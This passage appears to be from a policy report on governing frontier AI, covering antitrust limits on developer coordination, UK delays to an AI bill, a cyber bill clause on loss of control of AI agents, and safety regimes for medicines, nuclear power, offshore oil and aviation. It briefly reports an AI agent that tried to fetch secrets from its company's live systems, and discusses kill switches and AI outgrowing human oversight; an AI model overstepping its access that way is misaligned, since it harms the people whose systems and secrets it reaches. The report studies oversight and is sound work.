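Competing companies can break the law by agreeing to limit what they sell. An agreement among developers to delay their next models is such a limit, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust exemption when he called in September to "pace the frontier". The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called this sort of request "moat digging".

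The request responds to a real problem. Suppose three developers each believe their next model needs two more months of testing. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other two. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. If all three wait, none of them loses ground to the others, and the public gets better-tested models.

The same agreement would also let all three earn money from their old models for longer and with less pressure to improve. If they then persuaded cloud providers to refuse service to a fourth developer that would not join, they would have formed a cartel, even though they also had a safety policy. An outsider would find it hard to tell which of these purposes had mattered most.

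Rival brokers can follow FINRA's common standards without antitrust liability because Congress wrote FINRA's role into law. An authority that three companies set up on their own would not have that protection.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that coordination on the pace of development could raise problems under this article, particularly if it restricts innovation or puts new entrants at a disadvantage. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible, provided the standards do not stop other companies from entering the market or expanding.

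The treaty also allows restrictive agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. A shared test for whether a model helps people build biological weapons, published for any developer to use, would probably meet these conditions. A private pact to release nothing more capable for six months would be much harder to justify, because the companies would need to show that no milder measure could have made the models safe.

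An exemption from Congress would not apply in Europe. The Commission applies EU competition law to agreements that affect the European market, wherever the companies are based, and can fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

A legal waiting period avoids most of this difficulty. If a government orders every developer to wait 60 days, the companies don't need an agreement among themselves. Amodei's November outline therefore depends much less on an antitrust exemption than his September essay did, and governments that dislike a developers' cartel have some reason to prefer the outline.

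### A standard soon, or one that binds

Supporters of an industry body can argue that it would act faster than legislation. More than five years passed between the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act and the EU gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be running before the end of 2026. Thomas argues that a statute written for one generation of models soon needs revision, while a self-regulatory body can update a test at once and the supervisor can object afterwards.

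Such a body could also pay engineers the market rate, which governments struggle to match, and borrow safety researchers from the companies. The case for starting quickly became stronger once the White House plan stalled, since American developers could either build something themselves or wait for an administration that had not agreed on what it wanted.

Tom Wheeler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary body would achieve much. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," TechCentral quotes him as saying. He also warned that a process limited to the companies solves their problems and gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something". In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler judges efforts to govern frontier AI by whether they would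 turn companies' decisions towards the public interest.

He compares the Standards Authority with two international bodies, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks. Both succeeded, he says, because non-compliance carried real penalties. The comparison is imperfect, but the differences support his argument. Governments and public supervisors run both bodies, and banks must follow the Basel standards because national regulators have written them into binding rules. Companies would run the Standards Authority, and no regulator would make its standards binding.

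Wheeler is right about enforcement, but a suggestion can still be useful. A common test would let outsiders compare models that each company now measures in its own way, and a legislature could later make the test compulsory. He warns that ministers may treat the suggestion as a reason to do no more. A government could reduce that risk by announcing at the start that it will legislate if the body has no power to stop a release by a set date.

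### Applying the capture test to the designs

These designs are still proposals rather than policy, so none of them can be regulatory capture yet. The test is still useful for identifying where capture could happen and what would count as evidence of it.

The developers have supplied a standard for judging the public interest. All three chief executives say outsiders should examine frontier models before public release, and Hassabis and Amodei would both, at some point, let someone keep a model off the market. By that standard, the change from a federally supervised body in July to an unsupervised one in September was a step backwards that left the companies with more control.

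The companies do not seem to have caused it. According to Stan, they wanted federal oversight, but the administration could not agree to provide it. Blaming the developers would require evidence that they also helped defeat the executive order. The body had not opened by the end of September, so persistence is impossible to judge.

This could change once the authority exists. Suppose that British officials advised ministers to introduce a bill, the companies argued that their own authority made it unnecessary, and ministers then dropped it without any new evidence about safety. That would be good evidence of corrosive capture, and much stronger evidence if it happened twice. Companies could also cite the Dumfries House Principles to argue against a bill, but the argument would be weak because the principles do not claim to replace regulation.

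Hassabis's design raises the opposite concern, about barriers to entry. Tech Trenches argues that the leading companies would have power over the standards body through its funding, its early tests and the threshold that decides which models count as frontier. The post also warns that a fixed threshold would soon apply to small developers, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency roughly triples every year. At that rate, a capability that costs $900 million to train today would cost about $100 million in two years and about $11 million in four.

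The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't a reason to raise the threshold, because a dangerous model is no safer when it comes from a small company. Thomas also doubts that compliance costs would much hinder anyone who can afford to build a frontier model.

The tests themselves are more likely to create an entry barrier. Hassabis expects developers to help fix critical flaws found after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this quickly, but the maker of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. If the closed developers who help to write the early tests made such repairs a condition of passing, they would shut out open-weight developers. That rule might be justified for the most dangerous models, but closed developers should not be the ones to decide. The body should therefore have independent test-writers from its first day, as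 Tech Trenches proposes.

Requests for binding law from within the industry make it harder to accuse the industry as a whole of corrosive capture. Amodei has asked for an agency that could block his own company's products, which counts against the claim that "the developers" oppose regulation.

It can only partly be explained away. A company risks little by requesting something it does not expect to get, and the person who was the White House's senior AI adviser until June had said that there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. A company can also support regulation in general but resist its details, as OpenAI did with the AI Act. And a company that requests an American agency may ask for something different in London or Brussels.

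Anyone alleging regulatory capture therefore has to identify a company, a rule and a change to the rule's text. Anthropic's position on a blocking power will mean much more once a bill specifies which models the power covers, how long a block can last and who decides, because the company will then have to defend those clauses or lobby against them.

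## How the UK has moved towards legislation

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. By the start of December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to do this. It had come closest with a clause in a cyber security bill, and much of what that clause will do depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

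### The promised bill and its delays

There was already some evidence that a law was needed. Shortly before the election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the new AI Safety Institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the MPs considered this a breach of the Bletchley agreement and asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused access.

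The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, said ministers would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it listed no bill to do so. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had planned to publish a short bill before Christmas that would have required companies to hand over large models to the institute for testing. They held it back after Donald Trump's election, partly to stay in step with his administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Officially, the government remained committed to legislation.

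In June 2025 it emerged that the bill would be delayed again, this time because Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a larger one that also dealt with AI and copyright. That bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. Musicians and publishers were fighting the government at the time over whether developers could train models on their work without permission. Kyle's decision therefore tied a fairly simple law on testing to a dispute with no clear solution.

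The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026), but the government introduced no frontier AI bill in the months that followed. By the autumn Andy Burnham was prime minister, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), he justified this by saying that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that could escape human control, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country.

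John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to commit a crime. Even if Narayan had been right about the law, his argument would have been weak, because the companies whose frontier models people use in Britain can train them elsewhere. Banning training in Britain would therefore not make those models any safer.

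A few days later, on 12 October, Narayan's tone had changed. He said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

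### What two parliamentary committees want

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had called for an AI bill of its own design. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee objected that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased model might have a claim against the employer but none against the company that built the model, and might not know that AI was involved.

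The committee wants duties that increase with risk and apply to everyone from designers to users. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), high-risk systems could need approval before release, and the law could ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice and impose sanctions. The government replied to the committee on 20 November. Burnham gave evidence to MPs ten days later, but his office's account of the session did not mention an AI bill.

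On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which deals more directly with frontier models. It asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and lists ten weaknesses in the present system, which SCL summarises:

- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
- No public body has a legal right of access to models.
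- Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
- Controls on training, testing, containment and use inside the company are insufficient.
- High-risk systems do not need an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deployment.
- Developers have no general duty to report incidents and near misses.
- No public body can restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
- Safeguards are insufficient for models whose release nobody can reverse.
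- Victims lack clear routes to compensation, and liability is uncertain.
- Whistleblowers lack protection.

The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. It could order outside checks of a developer's safety claims, halt dangerous training runs and tests, postpone or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

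This arrangement would let AISI's scientists keep a cooperative relationship with developers while a new regulator issued the orders. But the regulator would need enough experts of its own to understand AISI's findings, and Britain would be recruiting them from the same small pool as AISI's scientists.

### Access and the power to stop, now and under the proposal

Suppose AISI asks to test an American developer's model before it launches in Britain. Today the developer can decline, much as Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. Under the committee's proposal, if the model belonged to a class that the law designated as high-risk, the developer would have to back up its safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access.

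Suppose the evaluators find on 20 February that the model can help an amateur break into a power station's control system, but the developer thinks its safeguards are adequate. Today AISI could not stop the launch. Under the proposal, the regulator could postpone the British launch until the developer fixed the fault. An update in May that weakened the safeguards would trigger a new assessment, and the regulator could suspend the service.

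The British regulator could not, however, stop the same model from launching in the United States, and someone abroad could then use it to attack a British power station. Nor could it easily pause a training run in California. Its power over a developer would depend on the developer wanting to sell in Britain, so it would protect British customers much better than it would protect Britain as a whole from a dangerous model. The regulator would have to block an open-weight model before release, since nobody can recall one afterwards.

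If the White House again asked companies to withhold models from AISI, a statute could also force a developer to defy Washington, break British law or keep its model off the British market. Ministers have some reason to worry that it would keep the model out of Britain. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that GovAI found 7 percent of model releases were delayed or withheld in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI statute, so something else must explain its 7 percent. The EU's higher figure may partly reflect the AI Act, though European companies and regulators differ from British ones in other ways too.

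### The clause in the cyber security bill

While the committees were asking for new laws, ministers and peers were trying to use a bill already before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, updates the 2018 rules that require essential services such as energy, transport and health to defend their computer systems. It extends those rules to data centres and IT providers, and requires organisations to report significant incidents within 24 hours.

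Several parliamentarians wanted the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI as well. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed a "kill switch" that would let a minister order a data centre, or an AI system running in one, to be shut down in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported him and that operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. When the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the Lords, the government answered that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Such a power would apply only to systems running in the UK.

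Lord Tarassenko's proposals came closer to addressing the gap in Britain's rules. He put forward three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, citing the Hugging Face break-in (Mondaq, *Digital Explainer*). In early September, ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

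The government tabled its own AI clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to let officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and secondary legislation will follow after consultation with industry. Secondary legislation means detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act, usually with much less debate than a bill receives.

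Smith describes a potentially very broad power in the bill, which lets regulators designate a company as a "critical supplier" to an essential service. If an energy company used an American model, or built a tool on an open-weight one, the bill could cover the model's developer, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems and require it to test its models. The bill would presumably not cover a developer whose models no essential service used.

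The bill requires critical suppliers to meet baseline security standards and introduces tougher penalties based on turnover, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). As introduced, it allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches. A developer with a turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined up to £800 million. The EU's maximum percentage for general-purpose models is lower, at 3 percent.

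Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower measure, a clause that lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Miller's company sells protection against badly behaved agents, so he has a commercial interest in a stricter rule, but he gives a good example of a near miss. One of his company's own agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, and because the defences held, there was no incident for the clause to cover. When the MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

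Miller and Smith can reach such different conclusions because the clause leaves so much to later regulations. Officials could use those regulations to demand routine tests from every major developer, or only to ask questions after something has gone wrong. Neither writer describes a power to stop a model's release, so even on a generous reading the clause would still lack one.

Smith also objects that the government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, when she expected a single day to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. This is a serious complaint, because the clause gives power over foreign companies on which Britain depends. It should also worry people who want strict rules. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026), which covers similar powers over online safety, describes fears that limiting parliamentary debate makes it easier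 for technology companies to lobby ministers directly.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 1 December the government was still promising to pass the bill, so the AI clause was not yet law. The government also planned another amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

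### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He said that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement and called this a dangerous "tipping point". AISI had briefed him in a letter, which he asked it to publish. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that, on the current path, AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control it.

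Burnham proposed four principles, which 10 Downing Street calls guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

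He wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them. The leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Before that, AISI is to publish proposed technical standards for other countries to discuss, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

The third principle is awkward for Britain because its own institute has no power to insist on checks. Burnham will be asking other governments to endorse a safeguard that British law does not provide. Twelve days earlier, the business committee had supported international talks but said they must not delay safeguards at home.

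Britain would need a law to enforce its part of the Compact, because G20 statements do not normally bind companies. Ministers could draft that law during the negotiations, and a clause on access to models would not need to wait for the Compact's final wording. There is a reasonable case for seeking an international agreement first, because the most dangerous training runs take place in countries where British orders do not apply, and an agreement that included the US and China could do far more than a British statute. But the Compact is at least a year away and may never be agreed.

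### Does the delay fit capture?

This history is a better candidate for corrosive capture than the Bletchley summit, because this time there was a promised law that could be dropped. The manifesto, written before the disputed decisions, gives the capture test an independent standard for the public interest. Policy then moved away from that standard. A promised duty to submit models for testing remained a request, which spared developers an obligation. The delay also lasted more than two years and continued under a new prime minister.

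It is again difficult to establish what role the industry played. Ministers and developers were certainly in close contact. The government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, the month the Guardian reported the first delay, and another with OpenAI that July. Both covered the use of AI in public services, support for the British AI industry and security research. According to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, the security minister asked leading AI companies in April 2026 to help build national cyber defences, in a speech that praised Britain as a destination for AI investment. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days before he gave evidence to MPs, and asked both what governments should do.

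None of these contacts shows that a developer asked for the bill to be delayed. By autumn 2026, some developers were asking for binding rules. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that OpenAI wanted governments to impose mandatory safety requirements on frontier developers. Amodei published his outline for binding legislation on the day Burnham gave evidence. These requests came too late to show much about what companies told ministers in the winter of 2024, when a short bill was apparently close to publication.

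Other explanations account for much of the delay. Ministers wanted growth for their own reasons. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, Narayan began his reply with new "AI growth zones" and access to computing power, though he was partly answering a question about growth (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Relations with Washington also mattered. The reported reason for the first delay was Trump's election, and AISI resumed testing the latest models in October 2026 only after work with the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Changes of personnel may have added to the delay, since the department responsible for AI policy in 2024 no longer exists.

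Dependence on foreign developers only partly explains why ministers did not attempt a narrow law on testing. Narayan said in October that much of the technology shaping Britain's security comes from abroad, which gives the government good reason to avoid upsetting its suppliers. Yet a week later the government tabled a clause that could apply to those suppliers anywhere in the world. News that Washington had restored AISI's access was about a week old, so the risk of losing it again must have been obvious. Dependence evidently did not rule out all legislation, and ministers who could attempt this clause could probably have attempted one on testing.

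Dependence also complicates the idea of capture. A minister may drop a rule because a company might move its investment or withhold its next model, even if nobody at the company has said so. The industry then gets what it wants without lobbying. In 2024 a House of Lords committee asked for safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" in government, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, and "inadvertent" capture describes this possibility well. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, however, capture requires deliberate action by the industry, so this would not count as capture, though it is still a problem that a statute might help to solve.

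The charge of capture is therefore unproven. The most useful evidence would be the draft of the short bill from 2024, the advice ministers received on it, and records of what developers said about it. If a company warned that it would withhold models or cancel an investment and ministers then shelved the draft, the case for capture would be strong. The consultation on the cyber bill's AI clause should be easier to judge if the government publishes its draft regulations before companies respond and then publishes the responses.

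## Binding safety regimes for medicines, aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil

British law has long required companies to convince a public body that a medicine, aircraft, nuclear reactor or offshore oil platform is safe before they sell or operate it, and that body can stop its sale or use later. No British law requires the same of companies that develop frontier AI models.

| Regime | Who must prove safety | To whom | When | On what evidence | Who can stop it |
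|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The manufacturer | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Before trials on people, and again before sale | Laboratory and animal studies, then clinical trials | The MHRA, by suspending or revoking a licence |
| Nuclear power | The site operator | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Before construction, and at later stages until the site closes | A safety case | The ONR, by ordering a shutdown |
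| Offshore oil | The platform operator | Health and Safety Executive (HSE), with an environmental regulator | Before the platform starts work | A safety case | The HSE, by prohibiting an activity |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer | Civil Aviation Authority in Britain; Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States | Before a new type enters service | Analysis, ground tests and test flights | The aviation authority, by grounding the type |

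### Medicines: a voluntary scheme, then a law

Until the 1960s, British law controlled the quality of some medicines and the sale of poisons, but did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe or effective, according to Emanuel, Rawlins and colleagues' *Thalidomide and its sequelae* (2012). Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957, advertised as safe in pregnancy. By the end of 1961 it had caused deformities in an estimated 10,000 or more children. The United States largely escaped, because companies there had needed to supply evidence of safety since 1938 and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug. Canada had licensed the drug, so requiring approval only helps if officials ask for good enough evidence.

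In 1963 a British advisory committee proposed an independent Committee on Safety of Drugs. Companies would voluntarily submit their evidence to it before testing a drug on patients and again before selling it. Two members dissented, saying that a voluntary scheme would not meet the need. The government replied that legislation was "bound to take time" and that safety should not wait for it (Hansard, 1963).

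The scheme worked well by most accounts. After its second year, the committee reported that its lack of legal powers had not hampered it, because manufacturers cooperated. Emanuel and colleagues, who included the chair of Britain's medicines regulator at the time, attribute this partly to the shock of thalidomide and partly to the companies' wish to avoid the FDA's stricter procedures.

In 1968 the health minister, Kenneth Robinson, told MPs that although the voluntary system had the industry's full support, statutory backing "should not be further delayed", as Hansard's *Medicines Bill* records. The committee also wanted its arrangements made permanent by law. Robinson thought four years of experience had produced a better bill than he could have introduced at the start. The Spectator (1970) complained that ministers were replacing a cheap system that had not made "a single important boob".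 Legal controls under the Medicines Act 1968 replaced the voluntary arrangements on 1 September 1971, according to Hansard's *Drugs Safety*.

This history is the best precedent for Britain's approach to AISI, and a more encouraging one than the voluntary schemes for chemicals and cars. It shows that a government can start with voluntary testing, learn from it and then write a better law. But ministers had announced in 1963 that they were reviewing drug law with a view to legislation, so companies cooperated while expecting a statute. We therefore cannot infer from their good record in those years how they would have behaved if the government had ruled out legislation.

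Hartley and Maynard (1982) reported that the Act delayed clinical trials, and they discussed a return to a voluntary scheme. The government later reduced the delays substantially by exempting suitable trials from needing a certificate. Emanuel and colleagues say that tighter regulation did not curtail innovation and call the 1960s a golden era for drug research. That is reasonable evidence about the American law of 1962, but not about the British Act, which took effect only in 1971.

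Today a company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then needs permission from the MHRA and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before giving it to people. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in a larger group of patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The MHRA then weighs the benefits against the risks and decides whether to license the drug for a stated use. Once the drug is licensed, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and the agency can withdraw the licence.

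Testing a medicine on a small group first limits how many people are harmed when earlier tests miss a danger. In 2006 an antibody called TGN1412 caused life-threatening reactions in six British volunteers, although tests on animals, including primates, had not predicted them.

### Nuclear power: a licence for the site

Nobody may run a nuclear reactor in Britain without a site licence, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The standard licence has 36 conditions. They require the operator to prepare safety cases for every stage from design to decommissioning, keep the plant within stated limits, control modifications, and report and investigate incidents. The ONR can also set "hold points", such as the first loading of fuel, which the operator may not pass without the ONR's consent. Another condition requires the operator to shut down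 any process on the site if the ONR tells it to.

A nuclear site licence covers an activity at a site, whether or not the operator sells anything. Imperial College London needed one for a small research reactor near Ascot. This is a much better model for frontier AI than ordinary product law, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing. A law built like nuclear licensing would apply whether or not a developer had put the model on the market, a question that may decide the EU's cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

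Operators also pay for most of the ONR's work, but they cannot stop paying and keep operating without the regulator. Industry funding is therefore less risky here than it is for a private AI standards body.

### Piper Alpha and the move to safety cases

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by the American company Occidental, and killed 167 men. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform regularly. It had also successfully prosecuted Occidental over an earlier accident in which the company's permit-to-work system, the paperwork used to tell one shift what another has taken out of service, had broken down. The same system failed again in 1988 despite the rules, inspections and conviction.

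The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told MPs that Lord Cullen's public inquiry had found that the inspectors paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety (Hansard, 1990). The government accepted Cullen's 106 recommendations. The main one was that each operator should have to submit a safety case, and that a new platform should not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

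Cullen also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the HSE, and the government did so in 1991. The department had overseen both oil production and safety, and Energy Voice notes that some saw this as a conflict of interest. The evidence of capture is weak, although people often cite the case as an example. According to Wakeham, Cullen did not base his recommendation on independence and found no evidence that the department had put production before safety. Wakeham was defending his own department, but the opposition's account also suggests neglect more than industry influence. Its spokesman, Frank Dobson, said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations, and quoted Cullen's finding that the inspectors were "inadequately trained, guided and led".

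A conflict of interest is a good reason to separate two jobs, even without proof that it did harm. The British government has such a conflict over AI because it tests developers' models while seeking their investment.

Safety cases have not removed the danger offshore. Thirty years after Piper Alpha, the HSE said some operators had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

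### How a safety case works

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator must present it to a regulator. The argument breaks its main claim into smaller claims that someone can check.

Suppose an operator claims that everyone on its platform could survive a gas fire. It might divide this into three claims: valves will cut off the gas within 30 seconds, the refuge will keep out smoke for two hours, and boats can evacuate 80 people in that time. The evidence would be valve tests, fire modelling and timed drills. The regulator can challenge any of it, or point out a possibility the operator missed, such as a storm that keeps the boats away. If the operator later adds beds for 40 more workers, the third claim no longer covers everyone on the platform, and the operator must revise its safety case.

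Piper Alpha had automatic fire pumps, but they were on manual control on the night of the fire. An inspector with a checklist might ask only whether a platform has pumps. To make a convincing safety case, the operator would have had to show that water would reach a fire even when the pumps were on manual.

The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it want to conclude that the system is safe, so it is useful only if a competent outsider tries hard to find the flaw in it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

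### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer must obtain a type certificate for its design. To do so, it must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the authority checks this. For large airliners, no single fault may cause a failure that would destroy the aircraft, and any such failure must be extremely improbable, which engineers interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. After certification, airlines, pilots and engineers must report safety incidents, including many in which nobody was hurt, and individuals in Britain must do so within 72 hours. The authority can then correct a fault across a whole fleet before it causes a crash.

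This system has made flying very safe, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. This violated long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

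American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives", but they were supposed to act for the FAA. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, according to figures from the transport department's inspector general cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

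The committee's investigators found that important facts never reached the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

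### Had Boeing captured the FAA?

The committee's staff blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". The capture test supports them, with some reservations.

The FAA had a clear standard for the public interest before the dispute. Its delegation programme was meant for well-understood or low-risk designs, so that officials could concentrate on new and safety-critical ones. MCAS was both new and safety-critical, although Boeing had not classified it as safety-critical. Several investigations concluded that the FAA departed from its own standard by delegating some work it should have kept.

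It is harder to show that the industry caused this. Much of the story is about concealment, and an official who approves a manual without knowing about a redesign may simply lack information. Two other findings are better evidence of capture. Several career officials documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, including one about lightning protection on the 787. The FAA also expanded delegation on the advice of a 2012 committee co-chaired by FAA and Boeing representatives.

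The inspector general had warned about weaknesses in the delegation programme by 2012, and in 2013 authorities grounded the 787 after battery fires, but delegation on the MAX still grew. In an FAA staff survey drafted in 2020, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

Some of this has other explanations. Congress had authorised delegation and pressed the FAA to work with industry, aircraft had become more complex, and the agency had limited staff. Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote its report. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the transport secretary judged the delegation system sound overall. Even so, the evidence of capture is much stronger here than in Britain's or the EU's rules on frontier AI.

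The capture was corrosive, since it weakened scrutiny, but it was weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, meaning that the public was still better off with the regulation than without it. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a record that is hard to imagine without certification. In December 2020 Congress also repaired some of the damage by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and giving the agency more control over which of their employees could act on its behalf.

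A legal regime also makes capture easier to detect. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, so it could trace who knew what and when. The charge against the Bletchley summit remains unproven largely for lack of such records.

### What carries over to AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, applies the FDA's approach to general-purpose AI models and recommends approval stages at which the developer has the burden of proof. The FDA approves a trial's plan before the trial begins, which makes it much harder for a company to choose an easy test after seeing how its product performs. AI developers mostly still choose their own tests.

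The AI Now Institute (2024) doubts that the FDA's approach works for general-purpose AI models. A drug has a stated use, so a trial can measure its benefits and harms, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The institute thinks FDA-style approval fits the finished application better. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in a later review that testing alone can't establish that products built on a model are safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

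This is a strong objection to certifying a model as "safe" in general, but a much weaker one to making a developer prove something narrower, such as that a model with its safeguards does not help an amateur make a nerve agent, or that it cannot get out of its test environment. Nuclear operators likewise identify particular accidents and show how the plant would cope with each, rather than proving that nothing can go wrong.

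The burden of proof can therefore carry over to AI for specific dangers. Inspection can too, provided the regulator can see training records, unreleased models and the developer's own test results. Incident reporting may be the easiest feature to copy, because it doesn't require anyone to agree on what level of risk is acceptable. Aviation-style reporting, which covers near misses as well as accidents, would go further than Britain's cyber security bill.

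The power to stop an activity carries over only partly to AI. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers faster than an airline can ground a fleet, but it cannot switch off open-weight copies held by others. A country can also act without waiting for the manufacturer's home regulator, as China, the EU and Canada did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. Grounding protected them because the aircraft could no longer fly there, whereas a national ban on an AI model would not stop people abroad from using it in attacks on that country.

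### Why numerical risk limits do not carry over yet

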